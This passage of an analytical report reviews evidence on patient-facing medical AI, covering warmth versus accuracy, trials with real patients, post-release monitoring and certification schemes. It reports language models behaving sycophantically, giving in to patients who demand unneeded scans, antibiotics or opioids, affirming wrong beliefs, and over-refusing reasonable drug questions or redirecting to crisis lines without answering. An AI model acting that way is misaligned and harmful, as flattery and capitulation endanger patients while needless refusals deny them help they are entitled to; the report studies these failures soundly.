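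Satisfaction is an even less reliable guide. Fenton, Jerant and colleagues (2012), in *The Cost of Satisfaction*, followed about 52,000 American adults and found that the most satisfied patients were 26% more likely to die during the study than the least satisfied, after adjusting for their health and other differences. Satisfaction almost certainly didn't cause the extra deaths. Sicker people may see their doctors more often and come to like them, and no adjustment for illness is perfect. But the result is a good reason not to treat high satisfaction ratings as a sign that patients are getting healthier.

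It is also unclear whether the results for human doctors apply to language models. A doctor's warmth may help partly because patients believe the doctor cares and don't want to let her down. Patients may not feel this way about a program, or they may feel it more strongly than expected. To find out, a developer could randomly assign patients to a warm or neutral version of the same agent, with the same medical content, then check whether they collected their prescriptions and how their blood pressure changed over the next six months.

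## Can a warmer manner make a model less safe?

Hippocratic AI treats its agent's manner as part of the agent's safety. In their 2026 paper, Mukherjee and colleagues call tone, pacing and empathy "first-class safety variables" because they affect what patients disclose, whether patients trust the advice and whether they follow it. For example, a patient who feels rushed may not mention that she has stopped taking her blood thinner, so the agent can't respond to the danger.

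The opposing worry is that a model trained to be kind will also become sycophantic and agree with patients who are wrong. People often soften bad news or avoid contradicting each other to stay on good terms, and a model that learns warmth from human writing may pick up these habits. Both sides could be right, since patients might tell a warm model about more problems and the model might handle some of them worse.

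### Five models trained to be warmer

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher trained five language models to sound warmer and checked whether they made more mistakes, in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (*Nature*, April 2026). They had GPT-4o rewrite the 3,667 ChatGPT replies in 1,617 conversations with people. According to an earlier preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), they told GPT-4o to keep every fact and add little length, but to write as if to a trusted friend, validate the user's feelings and offer reassurance. They then trained the five models to imitate the rewritten replies.

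The researchers tested each model on general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine, before and after this training. They made the medical exam questions more conversational, for example by changing "A 15-year-old boy presents with" to "My brother, a 15-year-old". The models answered in their own words, and GPT-4o marked the answers. The warm models' error rate on the medical questions was 8.6 percentage points higher than the original models', the largest increase on any of the four tests.

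The Oxford Internet Institute's summary (2026) gives the example of a user who asks whether coughing can prevent a heart attack. Most models correctly call the idea a hoax, but a warm model might call coughing "an interesting response" and add that it can sometimes provide relief.

The size of the effect depended on what else the user wrote:

| User's message | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
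|---|---|
| Question only | 7.4 |
| Question and admiration for the model | 5.2 |
| Question and sadness | 11.9 |
| Question and a wrong belief | 11.0 |
| Question, a wrong belief and emotion | 12.1 |

This pattern is bad for healthcare, where many people who ask questions are unhappy and some already believe a wrong explanation. The abstract gives an increase of 10 to 30 points, but most of these averages are near or below 10, so that range presumably describes particular models and situations.

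Any extra training can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the five models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten in a cold style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points above the original models' to 13 points below, and were consistently lower than the warm models'. The warm models gave somewhat shorter replies than the original models, but adjusting for length reduced the average effect of warmth only from 7.4 points to 7.0.

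Warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of broad knowledge and maths, except that the smallest model lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. A developer who reran only these tests after changing a model's tone could easily miss the problem.

### Was the warmth to blame?

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, argue that much of the damage came from the conversations used in training, not from the tone. They trained three small models on a larger set of ChatGPT conversations from the same source, using either the original replies or warm versions of them. These are the models' scores on multiple-choice medical exam questions:

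| Model | Before training | After original replies | After warm replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59% | 57% | 56% |
| Qwen3 8B | 66% | 63% | 62% |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 68% | 58% | 59% |

All three models got worse, but by about as much with the warm replies as with the originals. With 500 questions, a one-point difference could easily be due to chance.

This doesn't refute the *Nature* study, because differences between the experiments could explain why their results differ. Shi and colleagues used nearly ten times as many conversations, and that much training on old chats may harm a small model so badly that the chats' tone makes little difference. The cold-training control in the *Nature* study covered only larger models. Multiple-choice questions are also a poor test for the effect, because a model is more likely to compromise on accuracy when it is writing to someone who is upset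 or mistaken.

One of Shi and colleagues' results supports the original worry. They next used training examples that resembled the tests, which prevented most of the damage. But warm replies on every subject still lowered all three models' scores on a 125-question test of honesty under pressure, by 9 to 23 points. They also tried matching the tone to the subject, with professional replies for medicine, firm replies to users who wanted agreement, and warm replies for emotional support. This did better on the honesty test with all three models, and raised one model's score by 20 points.

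Mukherjee and colleagues say that Hippocratic AI's Polaris agent is concise when it clarifies a dose and gentler when a patient is overwhelmed. If it works as described, Polaris should be less prone to the problem than a model that is warm about everything.

Emotion in a question can also make a model too cautious. When Shi and colleagues added emotional remarks to medical questions, the accuracy of Llama with no extra training fell from 43% to 29%, partly because it sometimes referred people to crisis services instead of answering.

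### Patients who insist

Some patients keep asking for a particular treatment. In *SycoEval-EM*, Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 19 models in the role of an emergency department doctor. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, played a patient who wanted a CT scan for a migraine, antibiotics for a viral sinus infection or opioids for a strained back. Guidelines advise against all three. The researchers included the relevant guideline in the "doctor" model's instructions and also told it to be empathetic.

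The patient pressed the doctor over ten exchanges using one of five tactics, such as expressing fear, citing supposed research or claiming that a previous doctor always agreed. Gemini 2.5 Flash and two other models judged whether the doctor had given in, and leaving out Gemini's votes hardly changed the results. Two physicians reviewed 95 conversations and almost always reached the same verdict.

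Across 1,425 conversations, the models gave in a little over a third of the time, but the rate varied widely by model. Mistral Medium 3.1 gave in every time, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok-3 Mini never did in 75 conversations each. Seven models gave in less than 10% of the time, and six did so more than half the time. Newer models didn't reliably give in less often. GPT-5 Mini gave in 46.7% of the time, compared with 9.3% for the older GPT-4.1 Nano.

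The tactic made little difference to how often models agreed, with rates between 35.1% and 39.3%. The type of request mattered more, as models agreed to 44.0% of requests for scans, 37.9% for antibiotics and 27.2% for opioids. Peng and colleagues suggest that the text models learn from describes the dangers of opioids more vividly, while the harms of an unnecessary scan are delayed and less obvious. A hospital that looked only at GPT-5's overall rate of 17.3% would miss that the model agreed to 52% of requests for scans and none for opioids or antibiotics.

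The researchers ran the study in October 2025, so it doesn't cover the latest models. Few real patients argue for ten rounds, and the study didn't compare the models with human doctors, who also order many unnecessary scans. Two models never gave in during 75 conversations each, but by the rule of three they could still do so up to 4% of the time.

Peng and colleagues see a tension between empathy and following guidelines, because the responsiveness that makes a model engaging may also make it easier to pressure. But all the models had the same instruction to be empathetic, including the two that never gave in. The judges had a separate category for dismissive refusals and put none of those two models' refusals in it. A model can apparently refuse firmly without being dismissive, although the researchers didn't measure how empathetic the refusals were.

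A model under emotional pressure may hedge instead of changing its recommendation. *The Influence of Patient Persona and Affective Framing on Management Recommendations* compared chatbots' advice on 67 cases of unruptured brain aneurysm. When the patient expressed anxiety about treatment, Claude hedged in 19.4% of cases but did not shift towards a different kind of treatment. A test that recorded only the recommended treatment would have missed the hedging.

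### When the user is a doctor

Agreeing with the user is sometimes right, especially if the user is a good doctor. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, measured both the benefits and the harms. They gave 21 configurations of eight models 61 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, first without and then with a clinician's list of possible diagnoses and next steps. They instructed the models to do their own analysis.

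When an expert's list included the correct diagnosis, the models included it in their own lists 20.4 percentage points more often than they did alone. When a misleading list left it out, they included it 5.4 points less often. GPT-4o had the largest drop, at 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro hardly changed.

On these averages, a clinician's list would improve the model's if it contained the right diagnosis more than about one time in five. But this overstates the benefit, because some of the 20.4-point gain came from the model copying the clinician's list. A doctor gains little when the model repeats a correct diagnosis she already had, and if it repeats her mistake, she can take it for an independent second opinion.

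The misleading lists also contained next steps that could harm the patient, and expert clinicians had rated how severe the harm could be. On average, the models repeated 58.4% of the mildly harmful steps and 32.1% of those that could cause death. These figures seem to count any step that a model repeated at least once in 20 runs. Only 5.3% of the potentially fatal steps came up in more than half of the runs.

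A developer could therefore run each case several times and keep only the steps that recur, though this costs more and may discard some good ideas. Lopez and colleagues also found a cheaper remedy. When they told three of the models that the clinician was uncertain, the models regained the accuracy they had lost to misleading lists and still benefited from expert ones.

### Illogical requests about drugs

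Users can also mislead a model by accident. Someone who doesn't know that Tylenol is a brand of acetaminophen (paracetamol) might ask why acetaminophen is safer than Tylenol. In *When helpfulness backfires*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025) gave five models 50 requests of this kind. The most resistant model, Llama 3 70B, refused only 21, and GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini complied with all 50. These failures came from excessive helpfulness, since earlier tests had shown that the GPT models could match the brand names to the drugs.

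Telling the models that they could refuse and prompting them to recall the facts first helped a lot. With both instructions, GPT-4 and GPT-4o each refused 47 of the 50 requests and gave the right reason.

Training GPT-4o mini on 300 examples of illogical requests and good refusals also worked. The model then refused all 100 illogical requests about cancer drugs that weren't in its training data, up from 12 before. But it complied with only 15 of 20 reasonable requests, and Llama 3 8B, given the same training, complied with only 12. Chen and colleagues consider this a successful balance, partly because the models explained their refusals. Twenty requests are too few to measure precisely how often the models refuse reasonable requests, but a patient-facing agent that refused even a tenth of sensible questions about medicines would be a poor product.

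### How a kind conversation can be dangerous

Suppose a man had a stent put in a heart artery six weeks ago. He tells a voice agent that clopidogrel, the drug he takes to prevent clots, has left him covered in bruises. He says he has had an awful month, his wife is ill, and he wants to stop the tablets. The agent sympathises, asks after his wife, agrees that he knows his own body best and says a short break sounds reasonable.

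That advice could kill him, because stopping the drug so soon can let a clot block the stent. Yet he might truthfully report that the agent listened, cared, was easy to confide in and got to know him as a person, the four things Hippocratic AI asked about in its 2024 survey. By giving in to him, the agent could even score higher on a questionnaire that asks whether it helped him take control.

Stanford University (2026) reports on a study in *Science* in which chatbots giving personal advice affirmed users' behaviour too readily, even when it was harmful or illegal. Users became more convinced they were right, and they preferred the agreeable models. The study wasn't about medicine, but patients' ratings could also favour models that agree too readily.

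If Hippocratic AI is right that patients are more likely to follow advice from an agent they like, then a likeable agent's bad advice is also more dangerous. The man who was told to stop his tablets might have asked someone else first if the agent had been curt.

### Testing warmth and accuracy together

Separate scores for warmth and safety don't show how often a model is warm but unsafe. Suppose an agent is warm in 90% of 1,000 calls and gives safe advice in 95%. Anywhere from none to all of the 50 unsafe calls could be warm. A joint test would score every conversation for both and report how many were warm but unsafe. It would also need patients who are upset, mistaken and persistent, because otherwise warmth and accuracy rarely conflict.

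A first step is to score the same replies for both warmth and safety, as *Large language models as sources of diabetic retinopathy patient education* did with 300 replies from six chatbots. Perplexity had the fewest potentially unsafe replies but one of the lowest typical scores for empathy. However, the safety differences could easily be due to chance, and comparing chatbots' overall scores can't show whether the unsafe replies were the empathetic ones. Umucu and colleagues also scored both qualities, but the friendly answers used to train their models were always the cautious ones too, so the models never learned what to do when a carer wants something unsafe.

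*FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 500 simulated conversations, is probably the closest thing to a joint test. In each conversation, a language model plays a user who sends five messages and adapts to the replies. The benchmark scores sycophancy separately from "calibrated validation", which means acknowledging what the user feels without exaggerating it or taking over the user's decisions. A model can therefore fail by being sycophantic, cold or both.

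They tested eight recent models, four of them with three sets of instructions: a baseline, one that put accuracy first, and one that asked for both accuracy and proportionate warmth. The failure rates for two of the models were:

| Instructions | GPT-6 Astra: sycophancy | GPT-6 Astra: validation | Gemini 3.8 Flash: sycophancy | Gemini 3.8 Flash: validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 27.4% | 0.9% | 64.4% | 5.5% |
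| Accuracy first | 3.1% | 15.5% | 7.4% | 41.8% |
| Both | 8.2% | 0.9% or less | 24.9% | 0.9% |

Recent models still give way fairly often, and telling them to put accuracy first makes them much firmer but also colder. Asking for both accuracy and warmth avoided the coldness and kept most of the gain in firmness. But the researchers tuned those instructions against their own scoring rules, so the instructions may work less well elsewhere.

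FIGS also found that 94% of the sycophancy failures it cited came after the first reply, so a benchmark that grades only one reply, as HealthBench does, could miss many of them.

FIGS isn't a clinical test. One of its six subject areas covers health, along with finance and law, and its main failure rates for sycophancy and validation come from different sets of conversations. But Pulipaka and colleagues also scored all 500 conversations for validation, so a medical version could report both sycophancy and validation for each conversation.

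No developer of a clinical language model appears to have published a joint result for warmth and safety. OpenAI's HealthBench combines accuracy and communication into one score, while Hippocratic AI reports errors and empathy separately. Mukherjee and colleagues measured the whole Polaris system's clinical errors on real calls, but tested only the main model for empathy, using HEART's written conversations.

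That difference matters because the specialist models reasonably address part of the worry. On real calls, the main model alone had a 3.1% error rate on medication tasks, compared with 0.01% for the full system. If the main model agreed that the man with the stent could stop his tablets, a medication specialist model, which doesn't need to be trained to sound kind, might catch the mistake. Hippocratic AI could test this with the nurses who already phone Polaris posing as patients. Some of them could insist on stopping an essential medicine, and the company could score the same calls for both manner and safety.

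## Do good test results carry over to real patients?

Nurses who pose as patients know which symptoms to mention, but members of the public often don't. Bean, Payne and colleagues measured how much this matters in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (*Nature Medicine*, 2026), an Oxford-led randomised trial. In it, 1,298 UK adults read about a medical problem as if it were their own and decided what to do, some with a chatbot's help and some without.

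### What people did with a chatbot's help

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and agreed on the best response to each, choosing from self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, an emergency department and an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that someone in each scenario should consider. In one scenario, a 20-year-old student gets a sudden, severe headache, which could mean bleeding around the brain.

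The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four groups. Three groups used a language model: GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge. Each group gave 600 responses. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the best response |
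|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| People using any of the three | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

The chatbots didn't help people decide what to do or work out what might be wrong. People in the control group, who looked things up themselves, chose the best response about as often as people with chatbots, and their odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

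The second column matters more for safety than the fall from about 95% to under 34.5%, because the student doesn't need to know the name of a brain haemorrhage as long as he goes to hospital. On that measure the models working alone had a smaller lead over their users, because they chose the best response only 56.3% of the time even with all the facts. Llama 3 alone wasn't significantly better than the people using it.

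The conversations went wrong at two points. First, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, so they often failed to get the facts they needed or to use them correctly. Second, people left many of the models' correct suggestions out of their final answers. On average, a model suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. People listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, so they were only slightly better than chance at picking the right ones from the model's suggestions.

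Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16, the person's first message left out important information, and only seven of those people added more later. The models also made mistakes. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, and one got the correct advice to seek emergency care while the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

The researchers then repeated the experiment with a language model playing each participant. The simulated participants did better than the real ones, naming a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and choosing the best response 57.3% of the time. The simulation was also little help in predicting where real people would have the most trouble. Its scores for naming conditions had no relationship with real people's scores, and its scores for choosing a response had only a weak one. Exam scores were also a poor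 guide to how well people would do with a model's help. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on questions about the relevant conditions while fewer than 20% of the people using it got the scenario right.

Better simulated patients might predict real results more accurately, but a developer would have to show this by comparing them with real people. Until then, simulated patients are useful for finding faults in a model, but a good score with them is weak evidence that the public can use the model safely.

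The trial's participants weren't ill, and they earned £2.25 for taking part. Someone with a real headache might describe it more carefully, or might panic and describe it worse. The trial also used models from 2024. OPB's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026) reports OpenAI's response that an earlier study, apparently this one, used an older version of ChatGPT and that the company had since addressed some of the concerns. That may well be true, but nobody seems to have repeated the trial with newer models.

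### Letting the chatbot ask the questions

A doctor would ask the student how suddenly his headache began, rather than wait for him to mention it. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a 1975 study of 80 new outpatients. For 66 of them, the diagnosis doctors made after reading the referral letter and taking the patient's history matched the one they finally accepted. A chatbot that leaves the patient to decide what is relevant misses much of the information a doctor would get by taking a history.

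In *SymptomAI* (2026), researchers randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit app users to one of five AI agents. Agents that interviewed people about their symptoms before suggesting a diagnosis did substantially better than one that let the user lead, as most consumer chatbots do. The odds of a correct diagnosis were 2.56 times as high for the agents as for clinicians who read the same conversations. If the clinicians were right half the time, for example, the agents would be right 72% of the time.

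That comparison put the clinicians at a disadvantage because they couldn't ask questions. The researchers also relied on users to report what their illness turned out to be. Still, the result suggests that developers can fix much of the first breakdown in the Oxford trial by having the model ask better questions. The result doesn't address the second breakdown, because a correct diagnosis helps only if the user acts on it. And since every participant got an AI agent, the study can't show whether using one made anybody healthier.

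### Does ChatGPT Health recognise an emergency?

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, its consumer health tool, in January 2026. A month later, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) published *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, an independent test of the tool's triage advice, which tells users how urgently to seek care.

Clinicians wrote 30 scenarios in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as blood test results. The researchers made 16 variants of each version by changing details such as the patient's race and sex, or whether a friend played down the symptoms. For each of the 960 prompts, the tool had to choose one of four answers: monitor at home, see a doctor within weeks, see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department now.

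In cases with a single right answer, ChatGPT Health under-triaged 33 of 64 emergencies (51.6%), advising the patient to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. It over-triaged 83 of 128 non-urgent cases (64.8%), mostly by recommending an appointment for patients who could have stayed at home.

The first figure covers only two illnesses. ChatGPT Health under-triaged the asthma attack 28 times out of 32, and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, five times out of 32. The researchers also tested it on four textbook emergencies, including stroke and meningitis, and it was right all 128 times. Across all six illnesses, the under-triage rate is 17%. The study is therefore good evidence that the tool can miss an emergency, but not that it misses half of them.

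The researchers also found that a banner directing people to a suicide crisis line appeared all 16 times for a man who had thought about taking a lot of pills, but never appeared when they added normal blood results to his message. This failure is hard to excuse, because normal blood results don't make a suicidal man any safer.

OpenAI spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study was "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios". OpenAI also told Medical Economics that it had built the tool for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions, and that a limited number of users had access so far. In the study, the researchers had told the tool to choose an answer without asking questions.

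Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, checked how much the format mattered. They gave the same scenarios to six leading models, though not to ChatGPT Health itself, and varied the wording and the form of the answer. These are the results for the four emergency scenarios:

| Wording of the scenario | Form of the answer | Under-triage |
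|---|---|---|
| Original | One letter, with an explanation | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 35.4% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Free text | 50.0% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | One letter only | 20.8% |

The models scored worse when they could answer freely, whereas OpenAI's objection would suggest they should score better. But all the free-text answers graded as under-triage told the patient to get care the same day. Many added a condition, such as going to the emergency department if a glucose reading was high. The scale had no option for such advice, so the grading programs counted it as "within 24 to 48 hours". A physician who read a sample of 23 answers rated 20 safe.

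The format can't explain everything, though. In one scenario, a man with asthma had used his inhaler four times without relief, and his carbon dioxide level was slightly raised, a warning that he wasn't breathing well enough. With the original prompt, the six models sent him to the emergency department all 12 times. ChatGPT Health, given essentially the same prompt, sent him there in only three of 16 variants. The six models may have been newer or better than the one behind ChatGPT Health, but they faced the same restrictions. The physician in the second study questioned whether the asthma cases had to count as emergencies, so this may partly be a disagreement between doctors.

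Fraile Navarro and colleagues recommend letting the model ask questions and giving it answers that the researchers have scripted. This would test OpenAI's claim fairly without relying on a simulated patient's invented answers.

Newer models still miss some emergencies. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reports that ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged in four of its 50 high-risk replies to questions about breathing problems, Gemini 3.5 Flash in eight of 50 and Grok 4.1 in eleven of 50. Users also can't rely on a chatbot's stated confidence to tell them when it might be wrong. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), the chatbots reported high confidence in 95.6% of their answers, including all 23 in which they under-triaged an emergency.

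### AMIE in a Boston clinic

Google's AMIE had outperformed doctors in text conversations with actors before researchers tried it with real patients. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) recruited 100 adults with urgent care appointments at a primary care practice in Boston. Each patient chatted with AMIE by text up to five days before the appointment. AMIE took a history and suggested possible diagnoses, and the patient's clinician received the transcript and a summary.

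A physician watched every conversation live, ready to stop it if the patient was in danger or became very distressed because of the AI. No physician had to stop a conversation, but on three occasions one added something, for example to clarify when the patient should seek emergency care. After each conversation, the physician corrected any errors.

This is encouraging, but the study was small and its patients were at fairly low risk. Clinic staff had already ruled out emergencies, so the study couldn't test whether AMIE would miss one. The researchers also excluded people with mental health complaints or a known pregnancy, those whose main language wasn't English, and anyone who could use only a phone. Even with no stops in 100 conversations, the true rate of stops could be as high as 3%, by the rule of three.

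Two patients had to leave the study during their conversations because they wanted to discuss something other than the reason on their appointment record, a pregnancy in one case and mental health in the other. A patient-facing model has to handle such changes of subject, which wouldn't come up in a test with actors following a script.

AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis in 88 of 98 cases (90%), and its first suggestion was right in 55 (56%). Reviewers who didn't know the source rated its diagnoses and the safety of its treatment plans about as highly as the clinicians'. But they found the clinicians' plans more practical and cost-effective.

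However, the clinicians compared with AMIE could read its suggestions before they saw the patient, so good suggestions may have improved their scores. Their diagnoses also influenced the standard for judging AMIE. In 52 of the 98 cases, no test confirmed the final diagnosis, so a clinician who accepted AMIE's suggestion could have made it look correct. AMIE's accuracy was somewhat higher in those cases than in the ones with a confirming test.

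The study had no comparison group of patients who went to their appointments without using AMIE, so it doesn't show that patients benefit. It shows that a clinic can run such a system under close supervision, but not that the system would be safe without the physician watching.

### Fewer errors in Kenya, but no clear benefit to patients

The best evidence on health outcomes comes from AI Consult, a tool that patients never see. Penda Health, a company that runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, uses it to check clinicians' notes during visits. The tool, which runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o, shows green if it finds no problem, yellow for a moderate concern and red for a serious one. The clinician must acknowledge a red warning before continuing.

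*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared clinicians with and without access to an AI decision support tool across 39,849 visits. Independent physicians reviewed records from a random sample of visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. They found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with access.

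At first the clinicians often ignored the warnings. They left a red alert unresolved in 35% to 40% of visits, about the same rate as the group that couldn't see the alerts. The rate fell to 20% only after Penda made the tool more reliable, coached the clinicians and showed them how they compared with colleagues. The people in the Oxford trial also ignored good advice, and patients at home don't get this kind of coaching.

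Eight days after their visits, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. The difference wasn't statistically significant, and more than 60% of patients didn't answer the follow-up call. OpenAI funded the study, helped analyse it and selected the physicians who rated the records.

The University of Birmingham and others later led a randomised trial of the same tool, according to Michigan Public (2026). epocrates reports that the trial enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 Penda clinics. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the usual-care group, but the difference wasn't significant. Hospital admissions and deaths were also similar. Reviewers again found better notes, diagnoses and treatment plans in the AI group.

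Some of the improvement may have been only in record-keeping. A reminder to write down the patient's temperature improves the notes even if the clinician had already checked it. Many primary care patients also recover regardless of what the clinician does. Because treatment failed so rarely, a trial of this size would probably detect a benefit only if the tool prevented more than a third of failures. After adjustment, the results were compatible with anything from a 45% reduction in the odds of failure to an 8% increase.

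The tool may still make a big difference to a few patients. A clinician named Njeri told Michigan Public that it helped her find a probable heart defect in a baby she would otherwise have sent home. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis and started treatment. Stories like this are a good reason to run larger and longer trials, which could detect benefits too rare to show up in 14 days.

No serious adverse event in the trial was linked to the tool, which also gives some reassurance about harm. But a clinician decided whether to follow the tool's advice, so the result doesn't necessarily apply to an agent that deals directly with patients.

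### WellSpan and colorectal screening

Hippocratic AI's agents have had far more conversations with real patients than any of these studies included. In their 2026 paper, Mukherjee and colleagues summarise 13 months at WellSpan Health, where an agent called Ana held nearly 2 million conversations. Ana books more than half of the phone appointments for WellSpan's primary care practices, and its weekly talk time equals the work of 28 full-time staff. This is good evidence that the agent can do a lot of work, but the number of conversations is only weak evidence of their safety.

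WellSpan used the agent to call 11,000 women whose mammograms were normal. It reached 5,019, and 2,734 (24.9% of those called) completed the conversation. The completion rate in the colonoscopy programme was 30.8%. These rates may be respectable, since many people don't answer calls from a hospital or are busy when they do. We would need to know what share of patients complete calls from WellSpan's staff to judge them.

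Besides people who disliked the agent, the satisfaction scores probably leave out many who were hard of hearing, confused by it or too ill to talk. A phone agent is most likely to be unsafe for these patients, so a high average from everyone else doesn't show that it handles them well. WellSpan could learn more by having a nurse call a random sample of the patients who hung up.

A colonoscopy call should help patients prepare properly so that the doctor can see the bowel clearly, and patient satisfaction doesn't measure that. WellSpan could test the agent by randomly assigning patients to it, a nurse or the usual written instructions, then comparing how many arrived properly prepared and how many had complications. When it expanded call-centre coverage from half of its primary care practices to all of them, it could also have chosen at random which practices got the agent first and used the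 others as a comparison group.

In the colorectal screening study, the AI agent called English- and Spanish-speaking patients in their own language and offered them a test they could do at home. Among Spanish speakers, 18.2% opted in, compared with 7.1% of English speakers. Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that AI calls in a patient's language can meaningfully reduce disparities in screening, but both groups received the calls, so comparing them doesn't show the agent's effect.

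They may be right, but both groups got the AI, so we can't tell from the difference what the AI contributed. Screening rates had historically been lower among Spanish speakers, so more of them may have been willing to take the test but never had a convenient offer. A Spanish-speaking member of staff might have persuaded just as many, or more. Spanish speakers' odds of opting in were about 2.9 times the other group's based on the raw percentages, but 2.0 times after adjusting for demographic and call-related differences, so those differences seem to explain part of the gap.

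Patients who opt in still have to return the test and, if it finds blood, have a colonoscopy. A trial would give much better evidence on whether the agent reduces disparities if it randomly assigned Spanish speakers to an AI call, a human call or a letter, and counted completed tests.

### How harm comes to light after release

Even a good trial is too small to find very rare harms, so developers need to keep looking for them after release. The simplest method is incident reporting. At Penda, any staff member can report a safety concern, and a clinical team reviews every report. Korom and colleagues found no report in which AI Consult's advice had actively caused harm.

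Incident reports miss many cases of harm, because someone has to notice it, suspect that the advice contributed and know where to report it. This is easier in a clinic, where staff can see both the advice and the patient. If a chatbot tells someone at home that her chest pain can wait and she later has a heart attack, the hospital may never learn about the conversation and the developer may never learn about the heart attack.

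A second method is to audit the system's output. In the later Penda trial, experts reviewed 1,000 of the tool's high-severity alerts and judged more than 90% safe and appropriate, according to epocrates. An audit of alerts can't find cases where the tool should have raised an alert but didn't. In the earlier study, physicians found treatment errors in 33.6% of visits where the tool's final verdict on treatment was green. Physicians often disagreed about what counted as an error, so the exact figure is uncertain, but a green verdict clearly didn't rule out treatment errors.

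Hippocratic AI scores live calls automatically and also reviews transcripts, escalations and incident reports. Between June and August 2025, the share of connected calls that needed an immediate transfer to a human fell from 1.22% to 0.26%. The company presents this as an improvement, because unnecessary transfers can overwhelm staff.

The fall amounts to 9,600 fewer immediate transfers per million calls. Most of the avoided transfers were probably unnecessary, or the agent may have been making more routine calls by then. But if one in a hundred of those patients had a real emergency, the new system would miss 96 emergencies per million calls that the old one would have caught. The escalation model's reported error rate of 0.07% would mean 700 errors per million calls, though the company classifies all the errors it found as harmless.

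For clinicians without access to AI Consult, Penda's software ran in "shadow mode", recording what it would have advised without showing it to anyone. Hippocratic AI could check in a similar way, by running the old version silently on live calls and having clinicians review every call that only the old version would have transferred.

Random audits are less useful for rare errors. If the agent makes a dangerous mistake in one call in 10,000, clinicians who review 1,000 random calls have less than a 10% chance of finding one. They would do better to start with patients who came to harm. A health system could list everyone who was admitted to hospital or died within, say, two weeks of a call, and have clinicians read those transcripts for missed warnings. It could then compare the admission rate with that of similar patients whom staff called.

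WellSpan is well placed to do this because it holds both the call records and many of the hospital records, although it would miss patients who went elsewhere. A consumer chatbot company usually has only the conversation. If someone asks about a symptom once and never returns, the company can't tell whether they recovered, switched to another chatbot or died. OpenAI could attempt something similar with users who connect their medical records to ChatGPT, if they agreed, but those users may differ from others.

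## What do outside certification schemes check?

The main American certification scheme for healthcare AI checks whether a hospital has a process for looking for harm from the AI tools it uses. Its assessors don't test the models, and neither do the auditors for most other certificates that companies cite.

### The Joint Commission's certificate

The scheme came out of a partnership between the Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a non-profit group of health systems, technology companies and others. Joint Commission (2025) announced the partnership on 11 June and promised playbooks, tools and a certification programme. Guidance followed on 17 September (American Hospital Association, *Joint Commission unveils first AI guidance*, 2025). In May 2026 CHAI released governance playbooks, which more than 100 healthcare organisations helped to write (Healthcare Innovation, *CHAI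 Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*). The Joint Commission used them to develop the certification, which it launched on 1 June.

The certificate is for organisations that use AI, from large health systems to small rural hospitals. Applicants don't need to hold the Joint Commission's ordinary accreditation, as Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations* reports. The standards cover five areas, and the 2025 guidance, Joint Commission and CHAI's *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)*, gives a good idea of what each involves:

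- Governance: the hospital has written rules on using AI, puts someone with technical expertise in charge and keeps its board informed.
- Data management: it encrypts patients' data, controls who can see them and limits what vendors may do with them.
- Risk and bias: it asks vendors about known risks and about which groups of patients they tested the tool on. A tool developed on young, healthy patients may do worse with older ones.
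- Monitoring and validation: it asks how the vendor tested the tool, then keeps checking the tool's performance after installing it.
- Transparency and training: it teaches staff what each tool can't do and, when appropriate, tells patients that AI is affecting their care.

Monitoring matters most for a language model, because the vendor may update it several times a year. The guidance recommends comparing a tool's outputs with known answers, reporting errors to the vendor, and agreeing with the vendor on how it will tell the hospital about updates. But the guidance doesn't set a maximum error rate or a minimum number of test cases, so a hospital could follow it whether it reviews ten calls a month or a thousand.

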